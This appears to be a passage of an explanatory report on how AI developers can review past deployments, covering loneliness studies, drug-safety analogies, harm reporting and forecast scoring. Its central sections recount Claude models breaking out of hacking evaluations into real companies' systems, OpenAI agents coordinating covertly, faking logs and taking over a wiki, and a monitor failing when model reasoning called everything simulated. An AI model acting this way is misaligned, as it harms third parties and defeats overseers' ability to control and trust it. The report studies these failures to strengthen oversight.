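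### Longer studies

The best-known risk of a companion chatbot is that it takes the place of other people, and researchers have now followed users long enough to look for this. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters and other personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who remained strongly engaged with chatbots reported lower wellbeing, and this was mostly linked to spending less time with others in person. The study measured in-person time, wellbeing and chatbot use together at the follow-up, so it cannot show which changed first. The analysis corrected for the 63% of participants who dropped out, but such corrections depend on assumptions about people who did not answer the second survey.

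In another year-long study, of adults in four English-speaking countries, loneliness appeared to lead people to chatbots for company, and this use may then have made them lonelier (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). But according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, people who talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months.

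A randomized trial published in November 2026 instead took AI away from people who already used it (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). It recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the 14-day group. Participants in that group also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change detectably.

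Unlike a trial with new users, this design can reveal effects of use that began long before the study. The effect on loneliness was larger in people with older accounts, but it did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. A developer that followed only its heaviest daily users might therefore miss some of the people most affected.

Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness remained. In that survey, 76% of the 14-day group responded, compared with 66% of the other group, so part of the lasting difference could come from who stayed in the study. All participants had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer that people who depend heavily on it might refuse.

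Of the four studies, the one by Zhao and colleagues provides the best evidence that chatbot use can affect loneliness, because it assigned the ban at random and involved existing users. None of the four compared models, so a reviewer can use them to argue that developers should look for social effects, but not to decide whether a particular release caused any.

### What happens to drugs after approval

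Medicine has decades of data on how often safety problems surface after experts have approved a product. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) examined 222 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label) and public safety notices. Seventy-one of the drugs (32%) had at least one such event, and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

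Some drug problems surface only after years on the market. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years. Only half of the new boxed warnings came within the first seven years.

The delays look shorter for cancer drugs that the FDA approved early on limited evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 of these drugs had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. The study also counted ordinary label warnings, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Downing's. Its data are also censored, because a drug approved in 2020 had much less time to show problems than one approved in 2011. Both the share of drugs with a safety action and the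 median delay will probably rise. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies that associate faster approval with more safety problems later. This may be because shorter trials miss dangers, but regulators may also hurry the drugs that treat the gravest illnesses and carry the most risk.

At the pace Epoch AI measured, a new AI model would become the most capable about 31 times in 4.2 years. A drug stays the same substance, so a warning issued in its fifth year still protects patients in its sixth.

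AI developers know who used their product, when and for how long, while drug regulators can only estimate this from prescriptions. But regulators can use medical records to find out what happened to patients, and AI developers generally can't find out what happened to their users.

### A sepsis alarm that hospitals could have checked

Even when both kinds of record exist, years may pass before anyone compares them. The Epic Sepsis Model monitors hospital patients' records and raises an alarm when sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seems likely. Epic sells the record-keeping software that many American hospitals use, and hundreds of them had adopted the model before outsiders tested it thoroughly.

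In June 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised alarms for 18% of patients. About 12% of the patients who set off an alarm had sepsis. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) cite the 67% and 18% figures as an example of strong internal results that failed to hold up in practice.

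Epic disputed the findings. In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that the company had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The new version also relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, which are a poor basis for an early warning because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection.

Sepsis develops within hours or days, and the hospitals had recorded both the alarms and the diagnoses. One hospital system had about 2,500 sepsis cases in less than a year, so there was plenty of data. The delay came from the time it took someone independent to compare the two sets of records and publish the result. A developer that says it needs more time to collect evidence should first check what its customers have already recorded.

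### What reports catch

Users often notice problems that no test was designed to find, but they report only some of them. The number of genuine reports, R, depends on three things:

R = N × h × r

The number of harm reports is R = Nhr, where N is the number of users, h is the share who are harmed and r is the share of those who report it. We therefore can't work out h from R alone. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in February 2025, according to Phang and colleagues, and OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion in September 2026. That growth would have roughly tripled the number of reports even if the model had become no more dangerous and users no more likely to report harm.

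Public complaints worked well against the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the fault was easy to recognise, affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. Likes and reposts also showed how many people agreed. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Many of these cases had lasted for weeks, so the update could not have been their only cause. The Reddit accounts led to magazine articles but no comparable response from OpenAI. The delusions were harder to fix, but Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect that the pattern was also harder to see in separate personal stories.

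Counting posts can reveal slower changes. The same paper cites an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support appeared to increase substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Researchers could have spotted this almost as it happened. OpenAI wrote about the growth in personal use a year later, after the failed update. The posts would have given OpenAI a good reason to look at its own data, though they could not have shown how many users were affected or whether the model had caused the change.

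*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows the reach and limits of this method on a larger scale. Researchers at Google and the University of Edinburgh used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 575,000 that appeared to concern harm from AI. These included subjects that expert lists tend to overlook, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. In a sample the researchers checked, 70% of the posts the model had flagged were about AI harms. The model had wrongly rejected about one in 50 of the posts it didn't flag, which would amount to roughly 100,000 missed posts in the full set. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the general population.

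Knowing the number of uses isn't enough to work out the rate of harm if many errors go unreported. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied software that writes up doctors' consultations at a large American hospital system. Doctors left 467 written comments across 50,123 consultations, 72 of them about medication errors such as wrong doses, which is a rate of 1.4 per 1,000 consultations. But 415 of the 470 doctors never commented, and one doctor wrote 151 of the comments. Doctors can also correct an error without reporting it. If they reported one medication error in ten, the true rate would be 14 per 1,000.

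Vaccine regulators use reports as a reason to investigate further. The US reporting system for vaccines, VAERS, accepts reports of any illness after a vaccination, and analysts look for illnesses that appear more often than usual. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and later analysis of the reports showed that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Regulators could compare the reports with the number of doses given to each group and the normal rate of the disease. For a chatbot, the equivalent of the dose count is how many people used each version and for how long. The developer holds this data, so outsiders who collect reports cannot calculate a rate until the developer shares it.

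## What do old transcripts and old models reveal?

Users can only report harms they notice. A developer that keeps its transcripts can search them for harms nobody reported. If it keeps the models too, it can run them again to test why they acted as they did. Anthropic did both between July and September 2026.

### How Anthropic found four break-ins

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic started checking its own hacking exercises. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. On the first day, staff saw signs that some models had reached it, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day staff had identified three incidents. On 27 July Anthropic notified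 Irregular, the firm that had built the exercises, and tried to notify the three affected organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered this in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was about to investigate the incidents independently. They found the January break-in among the missed runs.

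Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

| Model | What it did outside the test | How the run ended |
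|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took user data from a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and in one run deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
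| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside system and read one person's private information | The model used up its computing budget |

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company has no legal duty to report an incident until it knows about it, and argues that the review shows how much work it takes to find out. But Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began the largest scan. It had found three of them within two days, by searching about 0.03% as many transcripts.

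Reviewers judging Anthropic's earlier sign-offs have to ask what the company could have learned with reasonable effort, and that search required little. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its new monitoring had missed evaluations and that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of their transcripts afterwards. In July, its staff knew what to look for because OpenAI had just described a similar case, and they had better models to read the transcripts than in January. But a routine search for outside addresses in exercises that were supposed to be offline would have needed neither advantage.

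### How the September review corrected the July one

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have mistaken real systems for parts of a simulation. It said the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real company. This gave Anthropic some hope that more advanced models would behave better, though it warned against drawing conclusions from three cases.

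By 31 August Anthropic no longer believed the problem was only operational, and on 9 September it also blamed misalignment, specifically recklessness and biased reasoning. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real.

The July mistake was to make strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on its repeated written statements that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have done this, and attributes the error partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

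Anthropic had good reason to publish the facts early, but it could have done that and left the cause open. It also already had evidence against its July verdict. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, and had then tried to get money for a phone number to open the account it needed. In the July post, Anthropic itself said that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

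The exercises were meant to run offline but did not, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if they had. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into someone else's system.

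METR's independent investigation of the break-ins could change the verdict again. In early November, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* described the investigation as separate from the report on Anthropic that METR had just published. METR does not appear to have released its findings yet.

### Replaying the decisions

In a replay, staff cut a transcript at a chosen point, change something the model has just seen, and have the model continue many times. They compare the results with replays of the unedited transcript. If the model behaves differently, the edit is probably the cause.

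For Mythos 5, Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When signs of simulation were added to the transcript, the model almost never wrote that its target might be real. It did so about 11% of the time with the unedited transcript and about 88% of the time when signs of reality were added. Yet it went ahead about 45% of the time in all three cases. It abandoned the original plan only when the transcript said outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

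Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, so adding a record of the company's registration made no difference. In the unedited replays, it continued to interact with the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Clearer limits would probably have prevented this incident.

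The replays also undermined the most encouraging finding from July. When Anthropic re-ran the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of stopping within 200. If its decisions depended on one another, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

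Instructions also became less effective as the models worked. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when it had just read a reminder of the task's limits, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. A warning at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore do little.

Replays have their own weaknesses. The model starts from a transcript in which it has already misbehaved, so it may be continuing what it began, and in longer replays another Claude model has to invent the responses of outside systems. Small edits can also change the results. Adding a neutral sentence to the start of the research model's reasoning made it back off 14% of the time, up from 5.5%. Differences between versions of a transcript are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

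### Questioning the model afterwards

Staff can also cut a transcript short and insert a question, as if a person had interrupted the run. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to enter the real company's system, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When staff then asked who had given permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that the permission did not. The second question may have led the model to reason more carefully, or to guess the answer the questioner wanted.

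Mythos 5's answers depended on who it expected to read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when told that its answer was a private note. Its answers also changed during the run. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that it might affect real systems, but by the time it published, it almost never did.

To check whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the run in isolation. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but something about the task or its own earlier actions had biased it.

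Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity for signs of doubt that the model had not written down. Anthropic found some, but considers them weak evidence because the tools for reading that activity can produce false explanations.

### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic gave old transcripts to newer models and had them continue for a single turn. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 generally behaved better than the models that had caused the incidents, but Opus 5 almost never backed off when it took over from the research model. Because the newer models were continuing another model's work, this test is weak evidence of what they would have done from the beginning.

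Anthropic therefore also built a new scenario modelled on the incidents. It gave the models a hacking exercise on a realistic but simulated internet, which they could solve only by going outside the exercise's limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

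The newer models are much better than Mythos 5 by this measure, but no better than the older models involved in the real incidents. Opus 4.6 did something severely harmful in 21% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22%. The ranking also depends on the scenario. In coding tasks that gave models an incentive to leave their test environment, Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape most often, in 70% of runs, compared with 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1.

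Anthropic warns that an automated auditor was trying to provoke harmful behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Every time Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had correctly stated that its surroundings were fake. A model that attacks only fake systems would be harmless if it could always tell them from real ones, but the real incidents showed that Claude could not.

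These percentages also don't measure how often break-ins happen overall. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July involved one, or about 1 in 23,500. The rebuilt scenario measures how a model behaves when its task is impossible and the way out is open. To estimate the risk of deploying a model, a reviewer would have to multiply the break-in rate in that scenario by how often such conditions occur in practice, which Anthropic does not know.

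### A training decision judged in hindsight

The review also led Anthropic to reconsider a choice it made before it released Mythos 5. The company had designed a few training exercises to teach the model to accept limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for giving up. It trained one version with these exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version trained without the exercises.

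Anthropic now calls this "a mistake stemming from imperfect information". To study the effect, staff resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a wider set of such exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

This experiment supports using such exercises in future, but it doesn't show that the few early ones would have prevented the break-in. If Anthropic still has the rejected version of Mythos 5, staff could test this more directly by running that version in the rebuilt scenario and seeing whether it does better than 82%. Anthropic does not appear to have published such a comparison.

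Releasing the more usable version was defensible on the evidence Anthropic had, but it is less clear that Anthropic had enough evidence. It only needed to know which of the two finished models behaved worse, and more runs of the same tests could have shown this. It did not need to know whether the exercises had caused the small gap in the test results. Those tests might still have missed the fault, because Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning closely at the time.

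### Testing today's safeguards on old transcripts

A developer can also run its current safeguards on an old transcript to see whether they would have stopped the model. Anthropic tried several on the three incidents that it had disclosed in July, with mixed results:

- The cyber filters on the released Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, but they reacted almost immediately to the instructions for a hacking exercise, so Anthropic could not have run the exercises with them on.
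- A check on individual actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.
- A monitor that reads transcripts after the fact would have caught Opus 4.7 and the research model but probably missed Mythos 5, the most serious case.

The monitor missed Mythos 5's behavior because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% without it. With the research model, however, the monitor detected the harm only because the model described it in its reasoning. A developer could run the monitor on every transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

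Anthropic's newest monitors, which halt a run when a model tries to leave its test environment, reliably caught the behaviour. But Anthropic built them in response to these incidents, so an incident their designers had not seen would be a better test.

### What other searches found

OpenAI searched its records after the Hugging Face attack and found that the trouble had begun two months earlier. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on 12 May, asking for a missing file. In late May an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and also saw forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or understand its importance. Representative Casar's office, which is seeking answers from OpenAI for Congress, wrote in a letter that the company's security systems raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July,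 and that the company let the evaluations continue both times.

In OpenAI's case, reviewers needed the alarms and staff messages as well as the transcripts to see that people had noticed part of the problem but had not connected it to the rest.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers used a German wiki's edit history to rebuild deleted pages and found roughly 17,000 posts. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that six groups of investigators then identified more than ten other websites that the agents had used and OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI may have missed these sites, or known about them and said nothing.

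In the Medicare case, either OpenAI or the Australian government could have found the break-in, because OpenAI had the agent's transcript and the government had its own server's records. The agent got past repeated blocks, opened non-public files and wrote others to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. OpenAI's wider search may have found the breach, since the company logged it by 12 August, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

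Google learned of its incident from Irregular in late July. Anthropic had alerted Irregular to the faulty exercises on 27 July, so Anthropic's search probably led to Google's discovery. When several developers use the same contractor, one company's review can expose failures at the others.

Independent testers have begun to check their own records too. On 31 August, METR (2026) said it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its evaluations, and promised a fuller account. But the UK's AI Security Institute found problems in its runs. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet while looking for a way into a simulated network, though nobody had explicitly told it how it could use its internet access.

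### How many cases did the search miss?

A search can prove that an incident happened. If it finds nothing, reviewers need to know how many incidents it would have missed.

Anthropic's largest scan found all four known incidents again, but that is a weak test of how many incidents it misses. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The four were also alike, and the people who designed the scan already knew about them.

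Checking a random sample of the discarded transcripts wouldn't help much either. The first pass discarded about 472 million. To be 95% confident that fewer than ten serious incidents remained, reviewers would have to read about 122 million of those transcripts, roughly a quarter, and find no incidents.

Planting known cases is more practical. Suppose staff hide 50 realistic fake incidents among the transcripts without telling the people who run the search. If the search finds 40 of them, it catches about 80% of cases like these. If it also finds 8 real incidents, the estimated total is 8 / 0.8 = 10, so it has probably missed about two. With only 50 planted cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%, which would put the total between 9 and 12.

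If the fakes are more obvious than the real incidents, the estimate will overstate how well the search works. Staff also have to plant the fakes where the transcripts are first stored. Anthropic's July search overlooked a set of runs, and fakes planted only among the transcripts it searched would not have revealed the gap. A developer can also compare the number of transcripts with a separate record, such as its bills for computing time, to see whether any runs are missing.

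Another method is to compare two independent searches. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If search A finds A incidents, search B finds B, and M appear in both, the estimated total is:

N = A × B / M

In an invented example, A finds 12 incidents and B finds 10, with 6 in common:

| | Found by B | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 6 | 6 |
| Missed by A | 4 | About 4 |

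Search B found half of the incidents that search A found, so it probably catches about half of all incidents. B found 10, which suggests a total of about 20. Together, the two searches found 16 different incidents, which leaves about 4 that both missed.

The method requires the searches to be independent. If they rely on the same signs, they will miss the same quiet incidents and the estimate will be too low. Two searches by one company, using the same models to read the same logs, are unlikely to be independent. The outside investigations of OpenAI's agents come much closer to independence because they used the records of public websites. If OpenAI published its own list of the sites its agents had used, anyone could check what share of the sites outsiders found were on it.

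### What developers need to keep

Anthropic could investigate the January break-in only because it still had the transcript and the early version of Opus 4.6. To study the effect of its training exercises, it also needed a checkpoint from midway through the training of Mythos 5. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which is possible only if the developer has kept both.

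Checkpoints can also be useful before release. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" during tasks that had no reviewer, a sign that it was learning to please its graders. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared, discarding three days of training.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve every model it had released publicly, along with future models in significant internal use, for as long as the company exists. The promise may not cover early versions used only for testing, like the one in the January incident. If a version has run without its usual safeguards, developers should keep it for at least a year, because nobody found the January incident for seven months.

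They should also keep the test environments. Anthropic could not reproduce its exercises exactly, which is one reason its replays are uncertain.

Stored transcripts can be misleading if the models can change them. Investigators found that OpenAI's agents had faked records of their own actions and tried to alter logs, according to Representative Casar's office. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Developers therefore need to store transcripts where agents cannot edit them, and keep separate records of network traffic to check the transcripts against.

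Future transcripts may also reveal less. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers and outside experts consider its Astra model harder to monitor than its predecessor. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) objected in a letter to OpenAI that changes under way there would make it harder to detect abuse and to repeat this kind of investigation.

Keeping everything conflicts with privacy. Test transcripts usually contain little personal information, but in these incidents the models took data about real people, and that data became part of the record. Anthropic initially planned to release only one transcript, lightly redacted, to protect the organisations affected.

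The conflict is greater for conversations with users. European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and gives people the right to have it erased in many circumstances. OpenAI normally removes deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. In May 2025, an American court ordered the company to keep them as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users. The obligation ended that September.

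If a developer deletes conversations after 30 days and a harm comes to light after seven months, reviewers can't read the conversations involved. But keeping millions of intimate conversations for years exposes users to leaks and court orders. A developer could ask a sample of users for permission to keep their conversations longer. It could also preserve any conversation connected to a report of harm, where the law allows. For all other conversations, it could keep only which version of the model answered, when, for how long, and whether a safety filter was triggered. Reviewers could use those records to compare how heavily people had used each version, but not to replay a conversation.

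## Can a developer's earlier risk judgments be scored?

Every decision to deploy a model depends on the developer's predictions, such as that the model can't yet do a dangerous task, that it will rarely misbehave, or that a monitor will catch it if it does. A reviewer can later compare these predictions with transcripts and test results. This works well for frequent events but hardly at all for catastrophes, which are the main subject of risk reports.

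### The Brier score

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to grade weather forecasts that works for any forecast stated as a probability. Call the forecast f, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for that forecast is:

(f − o)²

A forecaster's Brier score is the average over all their forecasts. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a developer records four forecasts before it releases a model:

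| Invented forecast | Probability given | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model will finish at least half of a set of eight-hour coding tasks | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| The monitor will catch at least 90% of planted test cases | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Someone will get round the cyber filters within a month | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Staff will find a reckless action in at least one in 1,000 agent runs | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |

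The average is 0.275, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Almost three-quarters of the total comes from the developer's overconfidence in its monitor, so a reviewer can start by examining that.

A developer can't expect to improve its Brier score by stating a probability higher or lower than the one it believes. If the true chance of an event is p and the developer forecasts f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. The developer could still improve its score by choosing easy questions, so a reviewer should compare it with the score of a simple rule, such as predicting that the new model will behave like the last one.

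Four forecasts are too few to judge a developer, but fifty can be enough. If a developer makes 50 separate forecasts at 90% confidence and only 40 come true, it was probably overconfident. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time would get 40 or fewer correct only about one time in forty.

### Why estimates of catastrophe can't be scored

Suppose a developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% per release and a critic puts it at 1%. After a release without a catastrophe, the developer's Brier score is 0.000001 and the critic's is 0.0001, where 0 is perfect. Even if one release in a hundred ends in catastrophe, as the critic expected, the developer's average score is 0.00998 and the critic's is 0.00990. The developer's score is less than 1% worse, although it underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

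A reviewer can learn more by asking how much better one estimate explains the record than the other. A release passes without catastrophe 99.9% of the time on the developer's estimate and 99% of the time on the critic's. After n such releases, the evidence favours the developer by a factor of (0.999/0.99)ⁿ. For that factor to reach ten:

n = ln 10 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.303 / 0.00905 ≈ 254

It therefore takes about 250 releases without a catastrophe before the evidence favours the lower estimate by ten to one. At one release every seven weeks, which is how often a new model has taken the top capability score, that would take about 34 years. A single catastrophe would cancel all of that evidence, because it is ten times as likely under the critic's estimate of 1% as under the lower estimate of 0.1%.

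| Developer's estimate | Critic's estimate | Releases without catastrophe needed for ten to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | About 24 |
| 0.1% | 1% | About 250 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | About 2,600 |

Even this is too generous, because it treats all the releases as repeated trials of the same risk. The 250th model would be far more capable than the first and have different safeguards.

### Scoring the steps of the argument

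An estimate of catastrophic risk usually combines several smaller claims, and a reviewer can check some of those within weeks. For example, a developer might expect a model to make 20 serious attempts a year to get around its limits, the developer's monitor to miss 10% of them, and one missed attempt in 1,000 to end in catastrophe. The estimated yearly risk would then be 20 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.2%.

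Suppose the reviewer then finds 60 attempts in the logs, and tests with planted cases show that the monitor misses 30% of them. The estimate becomes 60 × 0.3 × 0.001 = 1.8%, nine times as high. The 0.001 is still a guess, but the reviewer has corrected the other two numbers without waiting for a disaster.

The claims to score are therefore the intermediate ones. The developer has to phrase them so that they can turn out false:

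| Claim in a risk report | Version that can be scored (invented) | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do long research projects alone | It will finish fewer than 10 of these 50 week-long tasks | Within weeks |
| Misbehaviour is rare | Fewer than 5 in 10,000 agent runs will use a forbidden password over the next quarter | After three months |
| Monitoring works | The monitor will catch at least 180 of 200 planted cases | Within days |

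Developers already have data of this kind. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made in August 2026. Its monitor blocked about one in 47,000, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. A billion decisions at that rate produce about 21,000 blocks, so even a small error in a forecast of the next month's rate would be detectable. The rate could also rise because Anthropic had made the monitor stricter, so a developer should also forecast the share of planted cases that the monitor catches.

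Risk judgments expressed in words are harder to score than those expressed in numbers. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic grades its component claims with phrases such as "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reviewer can score these judgments only if the developer specifies the probability range each phrase covers.

Under the version of Anthropic's safety framework that took effect in February 2026, the company's risk reports should include reviews of past decisions, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. These reviews could score earlier risk judgments, starting by listing each forecast in the previous report with its result.

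A developer can score well on the parts of a risk estimate and still get the total wrong, because it may have left out the way the catastrophe would happen.

### METR's review of March 2026

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. These reviews assess the reasoning behind a judgment, which a Brier score does not measure.

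In its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low but found significant issues with Anthropic's reasoning. METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, but accepted Anthropic's three other general claims.

One of their main objections was that the model might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them. The other was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic had relied mostly on a small survey of its own employees, and METR doubted that the survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

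METR also noticed that few of the claims could have turned out false. Anthropic had made few testable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete, and had never said how often the model would have to misbehave for that to count as a sign of dangerous goals.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR and revised its report. In one answer, it said that its tests of whether the model could do suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in the other experiments.

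### What the January incident changes

METR was confident partly because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. Nobody had yet noticed the January break-in, which Anthropic later described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The break-in happened in a test, so it does not contradict METR's remark about public use. It is also only weak evidence against the conclusion about catastrophe. The report dealt mainly with a model that pursues dangerous goals of its own, whereas Anthropic blamed the break-in on recklessness and biased reasoning.

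The incident weakens the inference from "we know of no incident" to "there was no incident". Suppose a dangerous model had a 50% chance of causing a major incident in those weeks and a safe one had no chance. If people notice every incident, a clean record halves the odds that the model is dangerous. If they notice only one in five in that time, a dangerous model has a 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 90% chance of a clean record, so a clean record lowers the odds by only a tenth.

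People may notice incidents in public use sooner than those in unread test logs. But two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed the break-ins, so METR should have given the weeks without reported incidents only modest weight.

The January incident also supports METR's objections to the report. The reviewers had listed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment missed, and warned that there might be more, some of it worse. The incident, which involved an early version of the model, was worse and had already happened when they gave that warning.

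### Right conclusion, poor grounds

In May, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR did not think the evidence supported this. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

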